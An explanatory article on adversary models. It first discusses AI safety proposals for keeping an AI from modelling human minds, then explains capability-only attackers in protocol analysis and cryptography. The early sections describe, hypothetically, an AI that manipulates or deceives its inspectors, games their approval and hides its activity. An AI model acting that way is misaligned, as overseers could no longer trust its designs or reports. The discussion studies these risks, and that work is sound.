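# Capability-only adversary models and models of attacker motives

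## Why would an AI be forbidden to model minds, and what does defence work ask it to model?

An adversary model states what an attacker can do, what it knows at the start and what counts as its success. Cryptographers use such models to prove that a protocol keeps its messages secret, and control engineers use similar ones to show that a vehicle stays within safe limits under any disturbance of a given size. Many standard models are capability-only: they list the actions and resources available to the attacker but not which actions it would prefer. Other security work depends on motive models, which predict or rank an attacker's actions from what the attacker wants and believes. An analyst who expects thieves to target the payroll system first because they want money is using a motive model, even if it is a rough one.

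When people do the analysis, the difference between capability-only models and models of motive is mostly one of method, since people model one another's minds whether or not the task calls for it. The difference becomes important under a proposal from AI safety research to build a powerful AI but keep it from modelling human minds. Such an AI might still do defence work, such as checking protocols or testing control systems, and capability-only adversaries seem the natural tool for it.

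### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, called the proposed system a "behaviorist genie". Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an undated article on a reference site he helped set up, defines it as an AI that cannot model minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which described what people did and avoided discussing what went on inside them. Plainer names are "mind-blind AI" for the system and "permitted model class" for the whitelist.

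Yudkowsky hoped that forbidding an AI to model minds would ease several problems. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, and an AI that runs and deletes such simulations might be doing wrong on a large scale. An AI that understands its programmers well can deceive and manipulate them. An AI that understands minds, including its own, can more easily redesign itself. And an AI that reasons in detail about a hostile superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might come under its influence. This last worry bears directly on security work because it concerns modelling an adversary.

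Such an AI would still have an excellent grasp of material objects and technology, which Arbital considers enough for some very important achievements. The restriction is not a complete safety plan, because designers would still have to solve most of the problem of building an AI that accepts correction. They would also lose several obvious ways of teaching it what people value.

How much defence work the AI can do depends on which models it is permitted. If it is permitted none, it cannot represent an attacker in any form. If it is permitted models of very simple agents, such as "a party that can read and send any message", it can do a large part of cryptography. The article gives conditions for permitted models but does not list them. The models must clearly not be sapient. The AI might be allowed a richer model of its programmers' intentions, though one still too poor to support psychological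 manipulation. It also needs a reliable way to notice whenever it is modelling a human, which includes modelling something that humans have partly affected. This last condition is a problem for defence work because humans have partly affected nearly everything a defender looks at, including network traffic, source code and passwords.

Yudkowsky sketched two ways to enforce the boundary. In one, the AI detects when a modelling problem may become one about minds and sends it to the permitted class. In the other, engineers build the AI from known algorithms, prevent it from improving itself and approve each new subject by hand. He conceded that the manual version would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI tried to open a new human-modelling domain every second.

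Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the Arbital article that it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the central problem much easier. In his view, if an AI stays under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble one way or another.

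### The case for and against human models

Kumar and Garrabrant argued the case at more length in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment. They used "human model" broadly, so that a system has one if, for example, it learns from ratings what people approve of or imitates how people reason.

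Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose engineers have built a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. They test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. On this argument, whether the engineers should now go ahead with the real city depends largely on whether the AI models people. If it has no model of people, it can't aim at their approval, so a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. But an AI that models its judges may produce designs that are partly good transit and partly good persuasion, and the judges can't separate the two by inspection because the AI has learned to satisfy that inspection.

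An example with invented numbers shows how much an AI's knowledge of its inspectors can affect the result. If half of the candidate designs are sound, and inspectors approve 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, then 90% of approved designs are sound. If the inspectors work just as hard but the AI knows enough about them to get 80% of its unsound designs approved, only about 53% of approved designs are sound.

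Kumar and Garrabrant compared the effect to studying for an exam from past papers, where a student's rising score becomes a weaker measure of how well they know the subject. They admitted that part of the problem remains without human models, because engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the AI are selecting for outputs that get past their checks. But they argued that this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises for approval as it runs.

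Kumar and Garrabrant were next concerned about bugs. The first very capable AI will probably differ a little from its design, and its faulty behaviour will depend on what it knows. If a system meant for a bounded task ends up maximising something without limit, it is better for it to maximise solved puzzles than a measure of human preferences with its sign reversed. Knowledge of people also helps a faulty system guess what its operators will overlook, hide its activity and manipulate them. An AI that accurately encodes what people value gives hostile parties something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about morally relevant simulations, which Bostrom named "mind crime", and, to a lesser extent, about agents arising inside a system that searches for good predictions of people.

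These reasons draw the line between permitted and forbidden models in different places. Someone worried about mind crime will exclude models detailed enough to have experiences, but won't object to a crude statistical profile of what inspectors tend to approve. The audit argument counts against that profile, however crude it is. Kumar and Garrabrant leaned towards the view that designers should model humans very well to the extent that doing so is a good idea, and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one. Yudkowsky's scheme falls somewhere between these extremes. Whether a particular adversary model is permitted may depend on which danger the ban is meant to prevent.

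The main argument against the ban is that it also rules out much human oversight. People can train an AI by scoring only its results, or they can correct its reasoning as well. Correcting the reasoning catches bad methods that happen to give good answers. It also gives the AI a lot of information about the people doing the correcting, since nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of human judgement. An AI trained without such correction may develop methods that no one understands, which is a separate danger. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves observed that five prominent lines of safety research rely on human modelling in their usual form, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

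Supporters of the ban can answer that a ban on all modelling of people is easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. An inspector who looks inside an AI may be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones is much harder. The strength of this argument depends on how well anyone can read an AI's internal workings, and much of the disagreement about the ban comes from how optimistic people are about that.

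Most useful tasks are vague until someone who understands what people want makes them precise. If the AI lacks that understanding, people must write the whole specification themselves, and explicit specifications often leave out things people care about. Even a dry technical task carries some information about whoever set it. Security is better placed than most fields to write such specifications, because its practitioners have decades of experience stating exactly which properties must hold.

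Hubinger, also at MIRI, gave the idea a more concrete form within machine learning. "STEM AI", the sixth proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Engineers would use transparency tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings) to check that it was not thinking about anything outside that sandbox. The expected benefit was a powerful problem-solver with much less ability to trick people. Hubinger thought that, in the limit of training, the best such systems would probably still acquire aims at odds with human ones, and that a model that kept to its sandbox might build other models that did not. He still thought the economic value could be very large, for example in protein folding. But STEM AI was the only one of the eleven proposals that could not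 help with alignment research, since its safety came from not thinking about humans at all. It might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without making that AI any safer.

A more recent proposal restricts the AI's stake in outcomes rather than what it may model. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a predictive model of everything observable, including human and AI behaviour. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal safety case, which, in LawZero's summary, rests on the predictor having no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. This design would not limit how closely the system could model an attacker's mind, so it avoids the difficulty about attackers and their motives that arises in designs that restrict what the AI may model.

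### Assumptions, goals and capabilities

Searching a protocol for flaws requires an adversary model, even though a protocol is a mathematical object and the search seems suited to a mind-blind AI. A complete adversary model has three parts: assumptions, goals and capabilities. *A Forensically Sound Adversary Model for Mobile Devices* (Do, Martini and Choo, 2015) compares seven published models by these parts. Assumptions are the conditions under which the adversary acts, such as its position in the network and the access it has at the start. Goals define what counts as success for the adversary, and capabilities are the actions it can take.

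Only three of the seven models fully defined the adversary's capabilities. One of the others had a "strong" adversary able to "launch software attacks", which is too vague to prove anything about. The Dolev-Yao attacker, a standard tool of protocol analysis, is one of the three that were fully defined. It controls the whole network, and Do and colleagues described it as close to omnipotent.

Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric*, filled in the three parts for a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Their assumptions cover how late messages may arrive, how individual machines may fail and how many machines the adversary can take over. Their capabilities come in seven types, among them listening to messages, delaying them, stopping a machine and injecting code, and each action uses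 up part of a fixed budget. As for goals, they wrote at first of the attacker's "intent", and then put a logical formula φ in its place. The formula describes a healthy state of the system, and the adversary succeeds by bringing about a state in which φ is false. In their simplest example two machines must agree on a value, stored as x₁ in one and x₂ in the other, with ∅ for "not yet decided":

φ = (x₁ = ∅) ∨ (x₂ = ∅) ∨ (x₁ = x₂)

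Either at least one machine must have yet to decide, or both must hold the same value. A condition like this, which must hold in every permitted run of the system, is a security property. An attack is a run that violates it, in this case one where both machines have decided on different values. The formula doesn't include the attacker's motive, such as money, revenge or practice.

Other papers describe more than the attacker's capabilities. *Attacks, Defenses, And Tools* (2022), a framework for attacks on machine-learning software, puts the attacker's specific goal and motivation under a single heading. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (2021) lists five attributes of an attacker, including strategy and decision-making, and describes decision-making as an algorithm that turns the attacker's capabilities into a plan. Such an algorithm need not involve any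 psychology, but it changes the analyst's task from working out what any attacker could do to working out what a particular attacker will do.

### Capability and motive

Suppose, for example, that a testing laboratory finds that a lock holds for ten minutes against a person with a drill and a set of picks. That rating is the same whether the person is a burglar, a jealous neighbour or an apprentice locksmith, but it goes out of date when someone sells a better drill. A shopkeeper whose guard passes every eight minutes can rely on the rating without knowing who might break in or why. Predicting who would want to break in is a separate task. The shopkeeper may guess that thieves prefer jewellery to stationery and fit the good lock to the jewellery store. That guess depends on prices, rumours and grudges, and it can be badly wrong even if every lock performs as rated.

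The adversary that Do and colleagues then constructed is a forensic examiner who has a suspect's phone. The examiner's ten capabilities include exploiting a security flaw, injecting code, decrypting data and deleting it, all of which would be just as useful to a thief. Unlike a thief, the examiner needs to bring untainted evidence to court, but the model represents even this need as a set of limits on action, such as a limit on running code whose effects nobody can report.

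In a capability-only analysis, the claim is that the security property holds for every sequence of permitted actions. The analyst doesn't have to predict which sequence the attacker would choose, and so doesn't have to know what the attacker wants. A motive model ranks the actions or assigns them probabilities, which change with the attacker's assumed wants. A rough test for telling the two apart is to change what the attacker wants, keep its powers and the security property the same, and see whether the result changes.

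Capability-only adversaries raise two questions for a mind-blind AI. The first is whether such an adversary counts as a model of a mind, and so needs a place in the permitted class. It still knows things, takes actions and has a condition of success, which is a good part of what people mean by an agent. The second is whether, if the adversary is allowed, the AI can use it for real defence work without indirectly relying on the attacker's motives, since somebody must still decide which powers to list and which property to protect.

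## How does the Dolev-Yao network attacker work?

The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network but cannot break encryption, and a short list of rules defines everything it can do. Dolev and Yao introduced it in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983) because they thought informal arguments for a protocol's security were prone to error and wanted a model precise enough for an algorithm to check.

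Dolev and Yao studied public-key encryption. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is the only way to decrypt it. This usually protects messages from an eavesdropper who only listens. Dolev and Yao considered an active "saboteur", who may also alter messages, replay old ones and pose as someone else. They assumed that the saboteur can obtain any message on the network and is a legitimate user, so it and other users can start conversations with each other. They also assumed that the encryption itself is perfect.

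Their first example shows how a protocol can still fail. Here {m}k is a message m encrypted with key k, and pkA, pkB and pkM are the public keys of Alice, Bob and an attacker, Mallory. Alice sends Bob a secret s as {s}pkB, with both their names outside the encryption, and Bob confirms receipt by returning {s}pkA. Mallory intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and passes it on. Bob follows the protocol and returns {s}pkM, which Mallory can decrypt.

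Alice and Bob can prevent this by putting the sender's name inside the encryption, so that Alice sends {s, A}pkB and Bob returns {s, B}pkA. Dolev and Yao proved that version secure. They then added another layer of encryption, with Alice sending {{s}pkB, A}pkB and Bob returning {{s}pkA, B}pkA, and found that this made the protocol insecure again. Mallory records Bob's reply, which has the form {t}pkA, where t is the pair ({s}pkA, B). He adds his name, encrypts the result for Alice and sends her {{t}pkA, M}pkA. This is a valid opening message, so Alice removes both layers and returns {{t}pkM, A}pkM. Mallory now has t, and with it {s}pkA. He sends that to Alice in the same way, and she returns s encrypted with his key.

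Dolev and Yao found an exact test for whether a protocol built only from layers of encryption and decryption is secure. Every message must be encrypted under at least one of the two users' public keys, and a user who applies their private key when composing a reply must also apply their own public key. In the first example, Bob fails the second condition because he will decrypt messages for anyone who writes to him.

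Some attacks in this model work only if Alice starts a conversation with a particular person, which she may never do. Dolev and Yao still counted a protocol open to such an attack as insecure, because they were concerned with the worst case. They did not have to estimate how likely she was to start that conversation.

### Terms and rules

Later versions of the model allow more kinds of message than Dolev and Yao's, whose users could only encrypt, decrypt, and add, check or remove names. Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, give a standard grammar. A message is a plain text p, a key k, an encrypted message or a pair of messages:

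m ::= p | k | {m}k | (m, m)

Messages in the Dolev-Yao model are symbolic terms, or structured expressions, rather than the strings of bits that a real network carries. Two encrypted terms are equal only if they have the same contents and the same key. Real encryption schemes can have extra algebraic properties, and some protocols that are secure in the model fail when engineers implement them with such schemes.

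Let H be the set of terms the attacker started with or has since seen, and write H ⊢ m for "the attacker can derive m from H". Each key k has an inverse k⁻¹ that undoes it. The inverse of a public key is the matching private key, and a key that two parties share is its own inverse. The attacker can derive terms by the following rules.

| Rule | If the attacker has | it can derive |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | a term m in H | m |
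| Pair | m₁ and m₂ | (m₁, m₂) |
| Split | (m₁, m₂) | m₁, and also m₂ |
| Encrypt | m and k | {m}k |
| Decrypt | {m}k and k⁻¹ | m |

Suppose that a server sends Mallory a session key k and a time t, encrypted for him, and then carelessly uses the same k to send a secret s to Alice. Mallory has his private key skM and has recorded both messages. He derives the secret in six steps:

1. {k, t}pkM, by looking it up.
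2. skM, by looking it up.
3. (k, t), by decrypting line 1 with line 2.
4. k, by splitting line 3.
5. {s}k, by looking it up.
6. s, by decrypting line 5 with line 4.

Without skM he could still pair the two recorded messages or encrypt them again, but no sequence of rules would produce s. In this model the attacker's knowledge is the set of all terms he can derive from H. That set is infinite, since he can keep pairing and encrypting forever, but an algorithm can check whether it contains s in finitely many steps. The algorithm opens everything it can with the keys it has, adds any new keys it finds, and repeats until it finds no more. The secret is safe if no permitted run of the protocol gives the attacker an H from which he can derive s.

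### The Needham-Schroeder protocol and Lowe's attack

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, had already assumed an intruder on every communication path who could copy, alter, replay and invent messages. They granted that this might seem extreme but called it "the only safe one when designing authentication protocols". Their public-key protocol is meant to assure two parties of each other's identity. Four of its seven messages fetch public keys from a server. The other three do the authentication, using nonces, which are random numbers made for a single use:

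- Alice → Bob: {Na, A}pkB
- Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb}pkA
- Alice → Bob: {Nb}pkB

Alice makes the nonce Na and sends it in a message that only Bob can open, so when Na comes back, she concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob does the same with Nb and concludes that he is talking to Alice. *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* gives two security properties for the protocol. When Bob receives the last message, Alice must have sent it, and only Alice and Bob may know Nb.

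Both properties fail in the attack that Gavin Lowe published seventeen years later in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (1995). Lowe assumed that the intruder is an ordinary user of the network, whom others may want to talk to. The attack interleaves two runs of the protocol. In run 1, Alice talks to Mallory legitimately, and in run 2, Mallory poses as Alice to Bob.

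| Run | Message | How the sender produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice → Mallory: {Na, A}pkM | Alice opens a normal session with Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory as Alice → Bob: {Na, A}pkB | Mallory decrypts Alice's message and encrypts its contents for Bob |
| 2 | Bob → Alice, intercepted: {Na, Nb}pkA | Bob replies to what looks like Alice's request |
| 1 | Mallory → Alice: {Na, Nb}pkA | Mallory can't open Bob's reply, so he forwards it whole |
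| 1 | Alice → Mallory: {Nb}pkM | Alice finds her own Na in the message and returns the other nonce |
| 2 | Mallory as Alice → Bob: {Nb}pkB | Mallory decrypts Nb and encrypts it for Bob |

Bob has now finished a run that he believes was with Alice, although she never started one with him, and Mallory knows both nonces. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank that accepts the nonces as proof of identity, Mallory can then order a transfer of £1000 from Alice's account to his own.

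The repair adds Bob's name to his reply, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}pkA. When Mallory forwards this to Alice, she stops because she expects Mallory's name and finds Bob's. Mallory can't change the name because he can't open the message. Lowe conjectured that the new version was safe against attacks that don't depend on the encryption method. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), he used FDR, an automatic checker, to find the attack and to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system. He then proved that this implied security in a system of any size. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (2008), Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner proved the repaired protocol secure when real cryptography implements the symbolic terms.

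The attack had gone unnoticed even though the protocol was famous. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Needham-Schroeder Public Key* (2002) records that Burrows, Abadi and Needham had even proved the protocol correct in their own logic, which tracks what honest parties may believe as messages arrive. According to Halpern and Pucella, earlier analyses had given the attacker full control of the network but had always treated it as an outsider. Dolev and Yao's saboteur was already an insider in 1983, but their algorithms did not cover this protocol because, in the protocols they studied, each reply only rearranged the previous message and added no fresh nonces.

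In Halpern and Pucella's formal version, an outsider is an insider with one added constraint, that no other agent ever addresses a message to it. Under this constraint the attack can't begin, because Alice never sends Mallory {Na, A}pkM and he never gets a readable copy of Na. Once the analyst removes the constraint, the rest of the attack follows from the five rules. Lowe therefore had to add a capability to discover the attack, but he did not need a theory of why Mallory would deceive Bob.

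### How the tools search every run

The attack on Needham and Schroeder's protocol takes six messages, but a protocol in use may have thousands of sessions open at once, and the attacker can use material from any session in any other. There are too many possible runs to list, so tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif reason about groups of runs, with variables in place of particular messages.

Tamarin represents the state of the world as a collection of facts. As *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) explains, both the protocol's roles and the attacker consist of rules that remove some facts and add others. For example, a rule might have Bob respond to a message of the form {x, A}pkB by creating a fresh Nb, sending {x, Nb}pkA and recording that he is waiting for Nb. Because x can be any term, this one rule covers every message of that form that an attacker could send. The analyst writes the security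 property as a logical formula about runs. Tamarin then assumes that a run violates the property and works backwards, finding which rules could have produced each message the violation needs. If every line of search ends in a contradiction, the property is proved. If one leads to a complete run, that run is an attack, and Tamarin displays it.

ProVerif translates the protocol and the attacker into logical clauses. Under one clause, if the attacker has {m}k and k⁻¹, then it has m. Under another, for Bob's role, if the attacker has {x, A}pkB, then it can get {x, Nb}pkA, because Bob replies to the first message with the second. ProVerif combines clauses to check whether "the attacker has s" follows from them. The translation discards some information about how often each step can occur, so ProVerif sometimes finds a derivation that matches no real run. But when it proves a secret safe, the proof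 covers any number of sessions. *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif* (Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann, 2026) connects the two tools so that analysts can compare them on the same model.

Neither tool can settle every case, because no algorithm can decide security for all protocols with unlimited sessions. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to Tamarin's proof search, notes that users can inspect an unfinished proof by hand to see where it got stuck. Tamarin found an attack in *Beyond the Finite Variant Property* (2026) only when a person guided the search, though with that guidance stored it found the attack again in about half a minute. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) extracted a model from WhatsApp's software, but neither tool could finish on a version of about 2,600 lines, so the analysis used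 a simpler one.

The tools can still find faults in important systems. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA*, Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer (2025) used ProVerif to analyze OPC UA, a protocol that connects control-room computers with automated equipment in facilities such as power plants. The security rules were spread over 528 pages in five documents. The protocol also has many configurations, with different kinds of encryption, login and session, and several can be in use at once. Diemunsch and colleagues therefore wrote software that varied the configuration and the attacker's powers to search for the boundary between cases where a property held and cases where it failed.

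They found eight new vulnerabilities and other weaknesses in version 1.05, the forthcoming standard, six of which also affected version 1.04. The OPC Foundation, which develops the protocol, acknowledged all of them, and most of the proposed fixes are now in the specification. Such an analysis guarantees security only against an attacker with the powers it models. As *The Secrets Must Not Flow* points out, a symbolic attacker can't exploit weak algorithms or learn anything from how long a computer takes to reply.

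### Knowledge that an attacker can compute

Protocol analysts often speak of what an attacker "knows", and Halpern and Pucella gave the word two exact meanings. They describe a protocol as the set of all its possible runs. At each moment an agent has a local state, which is the history of messages it has sent, received or intercepted. The agent cannot distinguish between two moments if its history is the same in both.

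An agent a implicitly knows a fact φ, written Kₐφ, if φ is true at every moment, in any run, that a can't distinguish from the present one. This is the usual definition in logic, but under it agents know far too much. Anyone who sees the number 91 implicitly knows that it is 7 × 13, because that is true in every possible situation, and anyone who sees a 600-digit number implicitly knows its factors for the same reason. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. It is serious in security because much encryption is safe only if attackers can't factor such numbers.

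Encryption never hides anything if hasₐ(m) means that m is part of some message a has received or intercepted, whether or not a can decrypt it. When Mallory intercepts {Na, Nb}pkA, the nonce Na is part of a message he has intercepted, both at that moment and at every other moment when he has the same history. He therefore implicitly knows that he has Na, even if he can't decrypt the message.

The other meaning is computable knowledge, written Xₐφ. Halpern and Pucella give each agent a knowledge algorithm, which takes a fact and the agent's history and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Xₐφ is true if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. Secrecy is then written as ¬Xₐhasₐ(Na), meaning that the attacker can't compute that it has the nonce. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare this approach with three other remedies for logical omniscience. It suits attackers because their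 limits are computational.

The attacker's algorithm now determines all of its capabilities. The Dolev-Yao attacker's algorithm gathers keys, opens what it can and returns "Yes" if it finds the message in question. Halpern and Pucella proved that it returns "Yes" exactly when the message can be derived using the Dolev-Yao rules for taking messages apart. An analyst can model a different attacker by replacing the algorithm, without changing the logic.

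The Duck-Duck-Goose protocol shows a limit of the Dolev-Yao attacker. An agent with a secret key sends the bits of that key over the network, one at a time. If the key is 1011, it sends 1, then 0, then 1, then 1. Anyone who is listening and knows the protocol has the key after the fourth message. The Dolev-Yao attacker does not, because it has no rule for turning the four plaintexts it received into a key.

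Fixing this with a rule that lets the attacker join bits into keys would make the attacker much too strong. Once it had seen a single 0 and a single 1, it could build every possible key, including the right one, and open any message on the network. Unlike the Dolev-Yao attacker, the listener knows that these particular bits, in this order, form the key. Halpern and Pucella put this information into an algorithm that returns "Yes" for the key if the bits recorded so far form it. They combine this with the Dolev-Yao algorithm so the attacker can use either.

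The analyst has to supply such information by hand, and a security proof covers only the inferences that someone has supplied. Guessing also has to be added by hand. Suppose a server sends Alice a random number n and she proves her identity by returning {n}p, where p is her password. A Dolev-Yao attacker that records both messages can't derive p, but a real attacker can encrypt n with likely passwords and see which result matches Alice's reply. Halpern and Pucella write this attacker as another algorithm, following a later model of Lowe's in which a guess succeeds if the recorded messages contain enough to confirm it.

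*Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) makes such an addition to an existing Tamarin model of WPA2, the protocol that protects many home wireless networks, by letting the attacker compromise keys that are easy to guess. The original analysis found key reinstallation attacks, which make a device reuse old key material. The altered model finds those too, along with an attack on weak passwords that the original analysis did not find.

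Guesses can also be wrong. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005), Halpern and Pucella allow algorithms that toss coins and sometimes err, and treat a "Yes" from one as evidence. As an invented example, suppose a test always accepts the right key and accepts a wrong one 1% of the time. If one candidate in a thousand is right, a candidate that passes has only about a 9% chance of being right.

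### What the mental words denote

The literature on these models contains many words normally used to describe minds. Each has a definite technical meaning, though whether anything mental lies behind it is a philosophical question.

| Word | What it denotes |
|---|---|
| Considers possible | A moment in some run at which the agent's message history is the same as now |
| Knows implicitly (K) | The fact is true at all of those moments |
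| Knows explicitly, or can compute (X) | The agent's algorithm returns "Yes" for the fact, given its history |
| Knowledge (of a Dolev-Yao attacker) | The set of terms derivable from what it has seen and the keys it started with |
| Guesses | Tries a term it has not derived and checks it against recorded messages |
| Believes (of Bob, after Lowe's attack) | Bob's role has reached its last step with Alice's name recorded as the partner |
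| Intends (a message for Bob) | The message has Bob's name in its address field |
| Tries everything | The definition of security covers every sequence of permitted operations |

The attacker model has no entry for wanting or preferring. The analyst writes the attacker's success as a formula, such as Xₐhasₐ(s), but this formula plays no part in selecting the attacker's next move. The Dolev-Yao algorithm also returns "?" for any question about what another agent, such as Alice, has, knows or can compute.

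## What does a polynomial-time adversary stand for?

The Dolev-Yao attacker can do only what its list of rules allows. Cryptographers who design ciphers can't rely on such a list, because they don't know what attacks someone might find. They let the attacker be any algorithm that works on actual bit strings, and limit only its running time. A polynomial-time adversary is any algorithm, possibly one that makes random choices, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n.

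The polynomial-time limit is a rough way to separate feasible attacks from infeasible ones. If an attack on an n-bit key takes n³ steps, doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits makes the attack eight times as long. Trying every key takes 2ⁿ steps, so the same doubling multiplies the number of steps by 2¹²⁸.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security through a game between two programs. The challenger creates the keys and answers whatever questions the rules permit, and the adversary is the arbitrary algorithm. A winning condition settles the result, and the adversary's advantage measures how much better it does than chance. For encryption with a shared secret key, a standard game has five steps:

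1. The challenger picks a random key k of n bits and a random bit b.
2. The adversary submits any messages it likes and receives their encryptions under k.
3. It submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger encrypts m₀ if b is 0 or m₁ if b is 1, and returns the result.
5. The adversary may ask for more encryptions, and then outputs a guess at b.

The adversary wins if its guess is right. Since a coin toss would win half the time, the advantage of an adversary A compares how it behaves in the two cases:

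Adv(A, n) = | Pr[A outputs 1 when b = 1] − Pr[A outputs 1 when b = 0] |

An algorithm that guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. The encryption scheme is secure if:

for every probabilistic polynomial-time A and every c > 0, there is an N such that Adv(A, n) < 1/nᶜ for all n ≥ N.

This means that, for every efficient algorithm, the advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length. Cryptographers call such an advantage negligible.

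Testing whether an adversary can tell two messages apart catches any useful leak. If a ciphertext revealed only whether its message began with a vowel, an adversary could submit one message that did and one that didn't, and tell which one had been encrypted. The game also rules out every scheme that always encrypts a message the same way, because the adversary could ask for the encryption of m₀ in step 2 and look for it again in step 4.

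Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) generalized this idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. A "judge" receives a sample from one of two sources and answers 0 or 1. The sources are interchangeable if every judge's answer is essentially unrelated to the sample's source. If the judge has unlimited samples and time, this tests whether the sources are identical. If both are polynomially limited, it tests whether any efficient procedure can tell the sources apart, and none can do so for encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1 under a secure scheme. Despite the name, the judge in this last version is a family of circuits of limited size.

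Like the Dolev-Yao model, these definitions cover every strategy, so a designer can't defend a weak scheme by arguing that no sensible attacker would ask for a thousand encryptions of the same word. The definitions also don't depend on the attacker's aims, although some cryptographers study adversaries that fear detection or seek profit.

The formal definition describes what happens as keys grow, so it gives no guarantee for a key of any particular length. For that, cryptographers use "concrete security", which relates an adversary's exact resources to its exact chance of success. For example, an attacker who tests 2⁸⁰ different keys against a cipher with a random 128-bit key has a 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding the right one, or about one in 281 trillion. A million computers that each tested a billion keys a second would need about 38 years to test 2⁸⁰ keys.

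This calculation covers only guessing. A flaw in the cipher might allow a much faster attack, and nobody has proved that a practical cipher resists every efficient algorithm. Such a proof for encryption that reuses a short key would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers therefore prove most of their results by assuming that some other problem is hard.

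### Turning an attacker into a problem-solver

Cryptographers prove a system secure by reduction. They assume that some algorithm A breaks the system, without assuming anything about how A works, and build a second algorithm that runs A and uses its output to solve a hard problem. If nobody can solve that problem, then nobody has an algorithm that breaks the system.

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006) uses digital signatures as one example. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Many signature schemes take only short inputs, so software first applies a hash function H, which turns a document of any length into a string of n bits, and then signs the hash. There are more documents than hashes, so some documents must have the same hash. A pair of such documents is called a collision. If one of the two is harmless,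 anyone who has the pair can ask the owner to sign it and then attach the signature to the other, where it is equally valid.

A reduction shows that hashing creates no other new danger. Suppose A asks for signatures on documents X₁, X₂ and so on, and then produces a valid signature on a new document X*. If X* has the same hash as one of the earlier documents, A has found a collision. Otherwise, A has produced a signature on an n-bit string that the owner never signed, so it has broken the original signature scheme.

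The proof turns these two cases into two algorithms. Algorithm C creates its own pair of keys, runs A, and hashes and signs each document that A submits. When A finishes, C looks for an earlier document with the same hash as X*. Algorithm B attacks the original scheme. It also runs A, but it sends each hash to the real owner for signing, and at the end it submits the hash of X* with A's signature. A can't tell that it is running inside another program, because it receives just what it would receive in a real attack. The advantages satisfy:

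Adv(B, original scheme) + Adv(C, collisions in H) ≥ Adv(A, hashed scheme)

If A succeeds 10% of the time, for instance, then either B or C succeeds at least 5% of the time, and neither runs for much longer than A. B and C only give A inputs and read its outputs, without examining its code, so the proof applies equally to an attack based on brilliant mathematics and to one that no one understands.

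### Knowledge as something another program can extract

Halpern and Pucella defined an agent's computable knowledge by the answers its own algorithm gives. Cryptographers also have a definition they can apply without seeing a party's internal workings.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) argued in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, the first version of their paper, that whether a message conveys knowledge depends on the recipient's computing resources. A message conveys knowledge if it gives the recipient the result of a computation that the recipient couldn't have carried out. Random bits convey none, because the recipient could have generated them by tossing coins. The paper gives the example of a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out the same conversations that the call would produce, there is no reason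 to call.

Their zero-knowledge proofs apply this idea. Take a large number x and a smaller number y. A square root of y modulo x is a number s such that s² leaves the remainder y when divided by x. If x is the product of two large primes that nobody else knows, finding s is believed to be very hard. A prover can show that y has a square root without revealing one by repeating the following steps:

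1. The prover picks a random r and sends u, the remainder of r².
2. The verifier replies with a random bit.
3. If the bit is 0, the prover sends r, which is a square root of u. If it is 1, the prover sends the remainder of rs, which is a square root of uy.
4. The verifier squares the answer and checks it.

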